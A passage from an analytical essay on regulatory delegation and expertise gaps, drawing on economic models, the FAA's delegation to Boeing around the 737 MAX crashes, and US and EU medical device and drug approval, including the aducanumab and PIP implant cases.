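The standard case takes the company's knowledge for granted, but companies have to pay for research. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), an expert who can study the problem in less detail at a lower cost learns only what she intends to pass on. In the machine example, a company that can credibly say only "low" or "high" would find out only whether the limit was low or high, so it would have nothing to hide. This is another argument for delegation, since a company that makes the decision itself can use everything it learns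 and has more reason to investigate.

*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, models the situation that the four-step argument describes. A legislature decides whether to give an agency power to regulate a firm. The firm has most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and bureaucrats find it very hard to build their own expertise. The agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself.

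McCarty finds that outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers as policy becomes more complex, because the agency depends on the firm for information. This happens even though the agency holds the formal power and nobody has bribed or persuaded it.

He also finds that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's goals differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will expropriate its investment. For example, a chemical company might spend heavily to find out how its plant could run more safely. An agency that is watching would learn what is feasible and require it, in a stricter form than the company would have chosen. A company that expects this will do less research. A tough agency therefore gets less information than a sympathetic one, but the sympathetic agency uses what it learns in ways that suit the firm.

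This is a serious problem for audited self-regulation, which relies on the company to generate the knowledge and on the agency to learn from it. But McCarty assumes that the agency can in practice learn only by watching the company. His model leaves out the row of the standard case in which the regulator runs its own test. His results show what happens if the third step of the argument is true, but they aren't evidence that it is.

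Stiglitz (2018), in *Delegating for Trust*, argues that the US Congress delegates because it lacks public trust. Agencies have to give notice, state their reasons and defend them in court, which makes their decisions more credible than a legislator's. Against the rival explanation that Congress lacks expertise, Stiglitz asks why it doesn't invest in its own capacity, or keep agencies as advisers and make the laws itself. Dessein's result partly answers the question about advisers, since a decision-maker gets less out of biased advice than out of delegation.

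If Stiglitz is right, Congress's reasons for delegating to an agency don't extend to the agency delegating to a company. A manufacturer's engineer may know more than the FAA does, but her decisions don't come with the public procedure that Congress wanted. Stiglitz doesn't claim that trust explains every delegation, and accepts that expertise matters too.

### Enforced self-regulation and complexity capture

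In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the best-known case for building oversight around the company's knowledge. One of their proposals was enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the agency approves them or sends them back. A compliance group inside the company, with some independence from its managers, checks that staff follow the rules. The agency audits that group, and breaking the approved rules is an offence.

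Under the scheme, a company can write rules that fit its own technology and revise them when the technology changes, while a government rule has to cover every company and soon goes out of date. Internal inspectors know where to look and can go where outsiders can't. A company will also find it harder to complain that a rule is unworkable if it wrote the rule. In terms of the standard case, Ayres and Braithwaite try to use the company's knowledge while shrinking b through penalties and a compliance group that answers partly to the state.

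Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, formalize part of this case. Their model compares having the government fill in the details of a vague law with having producers do it. Nobody knows the law's effects at first, and the rules need adjusting once those effects appear. The more uncertain the effects, the greater the advantage of self-regulation, because producers can adjust the rules at lower cost. But self-regulation also strengthens the industry's bargaining position with the government.

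The expertise gap plays a smaller part in Grajzl and Murrell's model than it first seems to. The government learns the law's effects at the same time as everyone else. The model assumes that rules cost less to change under self-regulation, and producers' superior knowledge is only one reason for that lower cost. The model is therefore an argument for flexibility, and a government that could amend its rules quickly would gain much of the same benefit. The model also leaves out conflict between a self-regulating body and its members, which is where enforced self-regulation would be most likely to fail.

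The agency's harder task is deciding whether to approve a company's rules. Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, describes how this judgement can fail among financial regulators. He defines complexity capture as a soft form of capture that affects even honest regulators who are committed to the public interest. They depend on the industry for the information they need to do their jobs, and they come to see the markets as the industry does. Traditional accounts of capture are about whether the public can control its regulators. Weber adds that regulators who rely on an industry for information have made the industry their agent, and have the same difficulty controlling it as the public has controlling them.

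Weber cites Ayres and Braithwaite's suggestion that capture comes partly from officials' wish for a smooth working life and their dislike of confrontation. Stronger penalties or a rival watchdog might help with that, but they would do less about complexity capture, in which the official doesn't realise that anything is wrong. An agency could compare several companies' rule books and ask why one is laxer than another, but this fails if the whole industry shares a blind spot or has only two or three companies.

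Weber thinks that more funding would narrow the gap in knowledge but not close it. He argues that modern finance is complex in the strict sense that its parts interact in ways nobody can predict, and that ever more detailed rules would make regulation itself arbitrary and opaque. He would rather simplify the parts of the financial system that the public most needs to protect, such as payments and savings, so that regulators have a job they can do. He criticises the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis for letting banks assess their own risks and draft the plans for their own orderly closure.

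Simplification, an option the standard case leaves out, lets the regulator narrow the range of possible answers. By the same arithmetic as before, halving the range cuts the expected loss from ignorance from 0.083 to 0.021, and delegation then beats guessing only if b is below about 0.144. But simplification has its own drawbacks. Opponents of restructuring the banks argued that it would impede innovation and restrict credit, according to McCarty's earlier chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013). The chapter also describes the compromise that won in the US Dodd-Frank reform bill, which left the industry's basic structure alone and gave regulators more capacity and power. This suggests that legislators did not regard the regulators' lack of expertise as fixed.

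### What the models assume away

All these models leave out much of what happens inside companies. Economists have tested some of the models' predictions in laboratory experiments, but a volunteer playing one role has no colleagues, boss or career to consider.

In most of these models b is a single fixed number, which describes a safety culture poorly. An engineer may want to delay a product that her manager wants to ship, and both may change their minds as a deadline approaches. Delegation can itself change b. An engineer who signs on behalf of the FAA may come to see herself as a public servant, or she may learn that signing promptly gets people promoted. The FAA would also have to discover b, which the models take as given. Downer's argument that the FAA can pick careful engineers by reputation implies that it can find people with a small b.

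The models also don't allow for lost skill, because the regulator decides only once. Suppose that b is 0.1 and that the regulator's own test has a typical error of 0.08. The expected loss is 0.0064 from testing and 0.010 from delegating, so the regulator should test. If it delegates anyway, perhaps to save money, and its staff lose practice until the typical error is 0.15, the expected loss from testing rises to 0.0225. Delegation is now the right choice, and an official who looks only at the current figures will conclude that it always was. The FAA's unions feared a similar loss of skill. Conversely, a regulator that keeps testing while its results are still poor may improve with practice.

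Crawford and Sobel's game also leaves out outright deception. The regulator knows b, expects the company to exaggerate and reads every message accordingly, so the company can be vague but can't fool it. A real company can falsify a test record, and a regulator that trusts the company will believe it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with one in which information is verifiable, so that people can withhold it but not lie, and then models people who can lie but lose something by doing so. A legislature can move a company closer to the verifiable case by requiring it to hand over its test records and punishing false ones. A regulator that knows which tests the company ran can also treat a missing result as bad news. But the company is punished only if someone notices the false records, and a regulator that runs no tests of its own may have to wait for a whistleblower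 or an accident.

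## Aviation: what investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off. All 346 people on the two planes died. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off software that kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA had approved the design in March 2017, after delegating most of the certification work to Boeing.

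Investigators then saw documents and questioned staff that outsiders rarely reach. Four groups reported on the certification:

- The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019.
- A panel of aviation experts chosen by the Transportation Secretary wrote the Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), which came out in January.
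- Democratic staff in Congress wrote the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which came out in September.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal auditor, published a timeline of the certification in June 2020 and a fuller audit in February 2021.

The investigators' findings help show whether the FAA missed the danger because it lacked information about the software, the skill to understand it, or the time to examine it.

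### How an ODA works

Boeing has held an ODA since 2009. By March 2019 slightly more than 80 companies had one, according to CRS, and 11 of them could help to certify new designs. While Boeing was developing the MAX, the system worked like this:

1. Boeing chose the members of its unit, whom the FAA called authorized representatives. The FAA supervised the appointment process but did not pick the people. Boeing paid and managed them, and a Boeing vice president led the unit.
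2. Boeing wrote plans for showing that each part of the aircraft met the rules. The FAA decided, plan by plan, whether its own engineers or Boeing's unit would judge the results. It considered how dangerous a mistake would be, how new the feature was and how much it trusted the company.
3. Boeing ran the tests and calculations. An authorized representative then decided whether the results for a delegated item met the rules, and an FAA engineer did the same for an item the FAA had retained.
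4. As the project advanced, the FAA handed over more of the items it had first retained. Its internal order on certification explains that its own involvement becomes less valuable as it comes to trust the designees.
5. The FAA audited the unit every two years, reviewed its work every year and issued the design's final certificate itself.

The special committee stressed that designees may not approve new or unproven technologies, exemptions or departures from FAA policy. On paper, then, the FAA delegates only the approval of things it already understands.

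The ODA also put Boeing's managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of questions FAA experts had to answer. Under the older system, each DER had a specialist at the FAA to talk to. JATR found that representatives could contact the FAA directly only about narrow technical points, and thought this stopped them from raising concerns freely. As in Liang's model, the FAA depended on managers to pass on what the engineers knew.

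The investigators counted the delegated work in different ways, but they agree that the FAA retained most of it at first.

| Who counted | What they counted | Delegated at the start | Delegated later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special committee | 93 detailed certification plans | 35 (38%) | More, but no final figure |
| Inspector general | Certification tasks | 28 of 87 (32%) in 2013 | 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016 |
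| JATR | Acceptance of certification plans | About 40% | More, but no final figure |

The fourth step has a weakness because the FAA's trust grows as it becomes familiar with a design, and that trust can carry over to later changes by the company that the FAA has not examined. Something close to this happened with the software involved in the crashes.

### MCAS from first assessment to approval

Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the MAX as a change to the existing 737, whose original certificate dates from 1967. The FAA therefore reviewed only the changes and whatever they affected. Boeing listed 12 significant changes. The eleventh, "system revisions", covered new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

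The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled close to a stall. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing presented MCAS as an extension of a system already used on earlier 737s. It reasoned that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and quickly flip two switches to cut the stabiliser's power. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rating mattered because FAA rules require more protection against failures with worse consequences. The FAA accepted Boeing's reasoning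 and agreed that pilots needed no extra training on MCAS.

The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after flight tests exposed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training told the auditors they did not.

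The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found that the FAA at first reviewed the safety documents for MCAS itself and later delegated them to the Boeing unit that did certification work on its behalf. As a result, the people with authority to judge the stronger version of MCAS were largely Boeing employees.

The House Transportation Committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In several cases, authorized representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to, although some raised the issues inside Boeing. The committee also concluded that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. This weakens the second step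 of the four-step argument, because "the company knows" can mean that one engineer knows while the person who signs off does not.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use the cut-off switches, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day's crew had no third pilot, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

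### What the FAA lacked

JATR concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing had assessed it properly. The House Transportation Committee read JATR as finding that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. This judgement is made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the main flaw was not hard to understand. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and an engineer who hadn't designed the software could still have asked what would happen if that sensor failed. The committee pointed out in a fact sheet on its reform bill that this reliance broke both an FAA requirement and a long-standing principle of aviation engineering (House Transportation Committee, 2020).

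The FAA had the legal power to demand any document it wanted, but it did not know that there was a changed assessment to ask for. The special committee noted that regulations do not require a company to tell the FAA about its design assumptions, although in practice the FAA learns of important ones when it reviews the company's methods.

When JATR reported, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. They included 24 engineers, only six of them senior, for about 1,500 Boeing representatives, or more than 60 per engineer. JATR found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The engineers had to supervise the Boeing unit as well as do the certification work the FAA had kept. This shortage of staff time gave the FAA a strong reason to delegate items it would have preferred to keep.

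Some of the office's engineers were new and had little experience of airworthiness work. JATR also suggested that engineers on the MAX may have lacked the insight to judge compliance because they had too little involvement in the project. This would support the unions' warning about lost skill, but the evidence is thin because JATR wrote "may" and did not test anyone's knowledge.

The assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly was a different kind of failure, since the FAA and Boeing both accepted it. The rules did not require anyone to test a mechanical fault combined with a slow or mistaken human response. A better-informed FAA might still have accepted the assumption unless it had run its own test with ordinary airline pilots and many alarms going off. That test would not have required Boeing's inside knowledge. The special committee later recommended testing several failures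 at once, with pilots like those who will fly the aircraft.

In two disputes the FAA seems to have had the expertise it needed. The House investigators found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, once over a rudder cable on the MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787. Hiring more or better engineers would not have helped if managers set their advice aside.

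### Pressure on the people who sign

In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the company's authorized representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". Boeing ran the survey before either crash, so its critics didn't shape the result. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as undue, and those who felt pressure did not necessarily approve a bad design.

A draft survey that a contractor ran for the FAA in early 2020 found similar worries inside the agency:

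- In the service that certifies aircraft, 54 percent of respondents said the FAA does not delegate certification work appropriately. Across the whole safety organisation, 43 percent agreed.
- In the certification service, 56 percent thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.
- Nearly half of respondents disagreed that the FAA makes safety decisions from data regardless of external pressure.

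Respondents gave these answers after the crashes, when confidence was presumably low, and any change to delegation would have put some of their jobs at stake. There is no earlier survey to compare the answers with.

There were also signs of trouble before the MAX was finished. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve a group of FAA enforcement cases and promised that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would "not advocate" for the company. That promise suggests they had not been acting only as the FAA's representatives. In 2021 the inspector general concluded that the structure of the unit still did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

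In January 2021 Boeing also admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Crawford and Sobel's model does not include outright deception of the kind Boeing admitted.

### The defence of delegation and the House's criticism

The special committee made the strongest official case for delegation since the crashes. It argued that FAA employees often come from industry but can lose touch with new technology after they leave, while designees work with that technology every day, so a system that relied only on FAA staff would fall behind. It also argued that without delegation or many more engineers, the FAA would delay safer designs. The committee rejected the phrase "self-certification" because the FAA supervises designees and the rules require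 companies to protect designees from commercial pressure. At the time the FAA had about 1,340 certification staff and 7,500 designees.

The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much, that the Boeing employees who represented the FAA could not act independently, and that the crashes came partly from regulatory capture. Despite their difference in tone, the House committee and the special committee agreed on a good deal. Both accepted that the FAA needs designees, and the special committee also found poor communication and outdated assumptions about pilots.

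They disagree on three main points:

- **Who approved MCAS.** The special committee wrote that the FAA retained approval of the flight controls "through the end" of certification. It then explained that the FAA had delegated the task after several years of review, which is hard to square with its first statement and closer to JATR's account.
- **Whether MCAS was new.** The special committee described it as an addition to a system with 200 million hours of safe flight. JATR called it new and novel. If JATR is right, MCAS was the kind of feature that the FAA's own policy says it should examine closely.
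- **Whether the FAA chose well.** The special committee found that the agency had acted appropriately in deciding how closely to involve itself in each plan. The House found that it had given away work it should have kept.

The most important point for the expertise gap is that a company's description of a feature helps determine who will examine it. Boeing had a strong incentive to describe MCAS as familiar, because a novel system would have attracted more scrutiny and might have required pilot training. In principle the FAA classifies features itself, but it relies heavily on what the company tells it early in the project.

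The House had better evidence on these questions than the special committee did. The Transportation Secretary had asked the committee to review the certification process, not to investigate fault or evaluate the aircraft's technical assumptions, and it worked mostly from briefings and interviews. The House staff received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from whistleblowers. But they worked for one party's majority, set out to explain a failure and looked only at Boeing's ODA. JATR observed that the FAA did not generally delegate the acceptance of certification plans to other companies, so Boeing may have been an unusual case.

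Both bodies also concluded that the FAA and Boeing had largely followed the certification process. The special committee saw this as a reason to keep the system and improve it, while the House saw it as proof that the system was broken, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed in less than five months.

If the rules allowed a design that relied on a single sensor and an untested guess about how pilots would react, having FAA staff apply those rules instead of Boeing staff might have made little difference.

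### An earlier warning: the 787 battery

Boeing's 787 had run into trouble under the ODA before the MAX did. Boeing's representative had accepted its lithium-ion battery without the fireproof enclosure that, according to the unions, an FAA specialist wanted. On 7 January 2013 one of these batteries caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 on the ground in Boston. After a second battery failed, the fleet was grounded for three and a half months.

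The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the most severe effects of a battery fire, and the FAA for reviewing Boeing's safety assessment without noticing that it left those effects out. Boeing solved the problem by putting a titanium box around the battery, much the same remedy the FAA specialist had first suggested.

The FAA had both the skill and the information in this case, since its own specialist had raised the danger. It either lacked the time to follow up or trusted Boeing's finding too much. Lithium-ion batteries of this kind were also new to large airliners, so leaving Boeing to judge them is hard to reconcile with the FAA's stated policy of keeping novel work for itself.

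In both cases the company's safety assessment left out or understated the worst outcome, and the FAA checked the assessment it received. A reviewer who reads only the company's analysis will find errors more easily than omissions. Confirmatory testing, in which the regulator runs its own tests, is one way to find what the company never considered.

### How much the FAA delegates, and how well it checks

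Official figures for the delegated share of certification work have changed little over time. The audits of 1993 and 2004 put it at 90 percent or more. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited by the inspector general.

These percentages count activities without weighting them by importance. The 2004 figure, from GAO, covered 18 programmes and about 13,600 designees, of whom 4,945 were doctors who examine pilots and 2,725 were engineering representatives. A routine medical examination and a judgement about flight controls could each count as one activity, so an agency could delegate 90 percent of its activities and still make every difficult decision itself. The MAX figures are more worrying because they concern the certification of a single new aircraft and MCAS was among the delegated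 items.

GAO also found that FAA field offices did not consistently follow the agency's own rules for supervising designees. In one region, a review in 2000 found no pilots who had wrongly received certificates, but inspectors were not reviewing the examiners' work every year as FAA policy required. GAO suggested three causes:

- The FAA's databases held little reliable information on how well designees performed.
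- Staff had too much other work.
- The agency did not require refresher training for everyone who supervised designees.

After a Swissair airliner crashed in 1998, killing 229 people, the FAA examined its programme for companies that approve aircraft modifications. In 2000 the reviewers recommended that the FAA regularly check whether its oversight policies worked, but by 2004 it had not done so. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of ODA holders still turned up mostly minor problems such as paperwork errors. Better databases, staffing and training would address most of these weaknesses without requiring the FAA to know as much about an aircraft as its manufacturer does.

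### A very safe record

Defenders of delegation can point out that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, according to the special committee. Designees did most of the certification work throughout that period. This is good evidence that heavy delegation is compatible with very safe flying, and anyone who predicts frequent disasters under delegation has to explain it.

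The fall in the death rate is weaker evidence that delegation made flying safer. The rate fell by more than 99 percent while the delegated share hardly changed, so something else probably accounts for most of the fall. The special committee credited a combination of technology, training, procedures and oversight.

The 2019 figure also excludes the two MAX crashes. Both happened in that fiscal year, which began in October 2018, but they involved foreign airlines. The committee put American traffic at about a billion passengers a year, so a rate of 0.6 per 100 million means about six deaths. Adding the 346 people who died in the crashes would raise the rate to about 35. That isn't a proper statistic, because it mixes deaths on foreign airlines with American passenger numbers, but it shows that a measure of American airlines can miss failures in American certification.

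Accident reports are biased toward cases where delegation failed. Investigators study aircraft that crashed, not the times a Boeing engineer rejected a bad part on the FAA's behalf. The reports can show how delegation failed in a particular case, but not how often it fails or whether FAA engineers would have made fewer mistakes. FAA staff flew aircraft with MCAS during certification and still approved it. Settling the matter would require comparing error rates for findings the FAA delegated and findings of similar difficulty it kept for itself, and none of the investigators had such data.

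### Reform, the door plug and the return of some authority

Congress had told the FAA to make fuller use of delegation in 2012 and again in 2018. After the crashes it changed direction. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, kept the ODA but tried to repair its weak points:

- The FAA must approve each new member of an ODA unit and give members an adviser at the agency, which restores some of the direct contact that DERs had.
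- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond.
- Companies face penalties for interfering with unit members.
- Large manufacturers must adopt formal safety management systems, as the special committee had recommended.

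Most of these measures deal with information and independence, and few with skill. Congress seems to have treated the MAX crashes mainly as a case in which the FAA did not get the information it needed.

The Act also ordered an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies with an ODA. In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its other staff over safety. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in ways that made interference harder, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against the unit's staff, for example through pay and the order of layoffs.

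Meanwhile, the FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and its own inspectors did the work. The agency evidently had the knowledge for this task, but inspecting a finished aircraft is much more routine than judging a new design, so this is weak evidence that the FAA could have assessed the whole MAX alone.

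FAA inspection had limits too. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA was issuing all MAX certificates itself when the aircraft left the factory, so ending delegation had not prevented the error. Its inspectors lacked information because Boeing had no record of the removal, and by the time they saw the finished aircraft, interior panels covered the place where the bolts should have been.

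The NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers, and criticised the FAA for failing to act on repeated problems with records of removed parts. After the accident the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month and put more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, to mid-2028, so the company's unit still takes part in American certification in 2026. In September 2025 the agency also returned part of the authority it had withdrawn, with the FAA and Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production, the stage at which the door plug's bolts had gone missing.

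## Medicine: comparing who tests and who judges

For much of the 737 MAX's design, Boeing ran the tests and its employees decided whether the results met the rules. Medical regulators mostly separate these two jobs, though who judges the results depends on the product.

| Product | Who runs the tests | Who judges the results | Who picks the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug (US) | Drug company | FDA | No choice |
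| Moderate-risk device sent to a private reviewer (US) | Manufacturer | Private reviewer recommends, FDA decides | Manufacturer picks the reviewer |
| High-risk device (EU) | Manufacturer | Notified body | Manufacturer |
| Software under the FDA's precertification proposal | Developer | FDA, partly by vetting the developer | No choice |

### One drug application

The United States has always relied on one central agency, the FDA, for these decisions (Van Norman, 2016, *Drugs and Devices*). Before a company can give a new drug to people, it sends the FDA its trial plan, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company and the agency usually meet before the large final trials to agree on which patients to enrol, what to measure and how to analyse the results. The company pays for the trials and hires hospitals and contractors to run them. When it applies for approval, it submits data on each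 patient as well as its own analysis. FDA statisticians rerun that analysis and try others, and inspectors visit some of the hospitals to compare the submitted figures with patients' records.

In 2020 the American company Biogen applied to sell aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. It had run two trials of the same design, which together gave about 3,300 patients a high dose, a low dose or a placebo. Biogen had stopped both trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent less than patients on placebo. In the other trial the high dose did no better than placebo. Biogen argued that the successful trial was more reliable because more of its patients had received the full high dose.

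The FDA's statistical reviewer reanalyzed the data and rejected that explanation. He concluded that the two trials conflicted and did not show that the drug worked. The FDA also consulted a committee of outside specialists, and none of the 11 members voted to accept the successful trial as primary evidence of a benefit. The reviewer and the committee needed the patient data, training in statistics and experience with the disease, but not Biogen's knowledge of how to make the drug.

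Other FDA staff found Biogen's explanation convincing, and senior officials approved the drug in June 2021. They used a faster route that let them rely on the drug's effect on amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, instead of on patients' decline. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen, with which it had written a joint briefing document for the committee. Biogen gave the drug up in 2024. The FDA had shown that it could judge a trial it did not run, but its statistician lost the argument inside the agency, much as the FAA's specialists did over the rudder cable.

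Having companies run the tests and a regulator judge the results suits drugs better than aircraft, because a drug trial has a comparison group. Nobody can test a control system by flying hundreds of airliners with it and hundreds without it, then comparing the number of crashes. The FDA also depends on companies for honest data. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected only about 1 percent of trial sites in the early 2000s.

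Fees also help the FDA do its own reviews. Since 1992, Congress has let the agency charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, the kind of power that the FAA asked for and never got. Critics say the fees make the FDA too eager to please the industry. But drug companies can't switch to a more lenient agency, whereas device manufacturers in Europe can choose another certifier.

### Private reviewers with the FDA behind them

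Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market without a trial like Biogen's. The manufacturer files a 510(k), an application in which it argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the scheme Congress created in 1997, the manufacturer may first send the application to an accredited private reviewer. The reviewer can ask the manufacturer to fix any gaps before passing it to the FDA, which can ask for more information before it decides.

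The FDA reviews every file again, so it can count how often it disagrees with the private reviewers. Its *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) covers files the FDA accepted for review from October 2022 to March 2026. By the end of that period, 233 had reached an outcome, and the private reviewers had recommended clearance for all of them. The FDA cleared 203 and refused 9. The other 21 ended without a ruling, mostly because of withdrawals. The FDA also requested more information 64 times during its reviews.

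A private reviewer could be rigorous and still never recommend refusal, because manufacturers repair their applications during the review and hopeless files may never reach the FDA. The nine refusals show that the second check does catch something, but the private reviewers weren't necessarily lenient, because two FDA reviewers might also disagree about a few files in every hundred.

The scheme has stayed small. Of the several thousand 510(k)s the FDA handles each year, about 70 go through it, and two of the nine listed reviewers handle 96 percent of those. It isn't especially quick either, as the average file in fiscal year 2025 took 141 days from reaching the private reviewer to the FDA's decision. Like Downer's health inspectors, the FDA could do any of these reviews itself, so it gains little expertise by delegating them.

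### Europe's private certifiers

No central agency approves medical devices in the EU. Under the directive that applied until 2021, the manufacturer of a high-risk device hired a notified body to audit its quality system and examine the design. If satisfied, the notified body issued a certificate that let the manufacturer put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU. No official then repeated the review, whereas the FDA does so with a 510(k).

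Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, compared devices under the EU and US systems. They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of these devices, 232 reached the EU market first, including 103 with no US approval, and 77 reached the US market first.

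Among the EU-first devices, 27 percent had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of the US-first devices. EU-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls after adjustment for time, type of device, regulatory route, company size and whether only the EU had approved the device. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

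The EU's quicker decisions also had benefits. For devices approved in both markets that required the strictest US review, US approval came a median of three years after EU approval, according to *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a report on the cardiology news site TCTMD. Hwang told the site that the EU does well at getting valuable devices to patients quickly, but also lets through riskier or ineffective ones because it does not distinguish between them.

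The difference in safety may not be due to private certifiers alone, because the EU and the US also set different standards. The EU required a device to perform as intended and be likely to be safe, whereas the US also required evidence that a high-risk device was effective. A government agency applying the EU's standard might have approved the same devices. *Quality and transparency of evidence for implantable cardiovascular medical devices* (2025) examined 71 widely used high-risk heart devices that received a CE mark between 2000 and 2021. It found no randomised trial of any of them that was completed and reported before the mark.

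Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020) also points to the amount of testing. It uses differences between EU and US rules to estimate how much testing of heart stents would benefit society most, weighing better information against delay and cost. The estimates suggest that US policy was about right and that the EU would have gained from more testing. In an LSE blog post, Grennan and Town put the best trial length at least 16 to 17 months above the old EU requirement, and warned against carelessly applying the stent results to other products. Their model concerns how much evidence a regulator should demand, and its results would be much the same whoever judged that evidence.

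Recalls are also an imperfect measure of how well a device was reviewed. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, studied 28,556 American devices and found that those that had passed the FDA's strictest review had 2.7 times the recall rate of devices cleared as equivalent to older ones. This is probably because the FDA reserves its strictest review for the riskiest devices, not because the review makes them worse. Hwang's adjustments may not fully remove such differences. Reporting habits also affect the counts. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, cites a UK study in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, far too fast for changes in the devices to explain.

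In the same UK study, researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as which body had approved them and on what clinical data. Only four manufacturers provided them. Notified bodies have been no more open. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email from one that called itself "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer" and regarded the clinical data as commercially sensitive. Even expert outsiders therefore had little chance of checking the notified bodies' work.

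### The PIP breast implants

Court cases have revealed one notified body's work in unusual detail. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants and hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. In March 2010 inspectors from the French health agency found that PIP had filled many implants with a cheap gel that did not match the one in its certification file. The implants had been rupturing unusually often, and tens of thousands of women had received them. PIP's founder was later sentenced to four years in prison.

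TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant inspected, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, brought the case. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

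France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), later reached a similar view. It noted that the fraud began at the end of 2002 and that auditors should have spotted inconsistencies in the accounts at their visit in November 2004. In a related ruling, the court said the accounts showed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none in 2004. The auditors had access to these figures.

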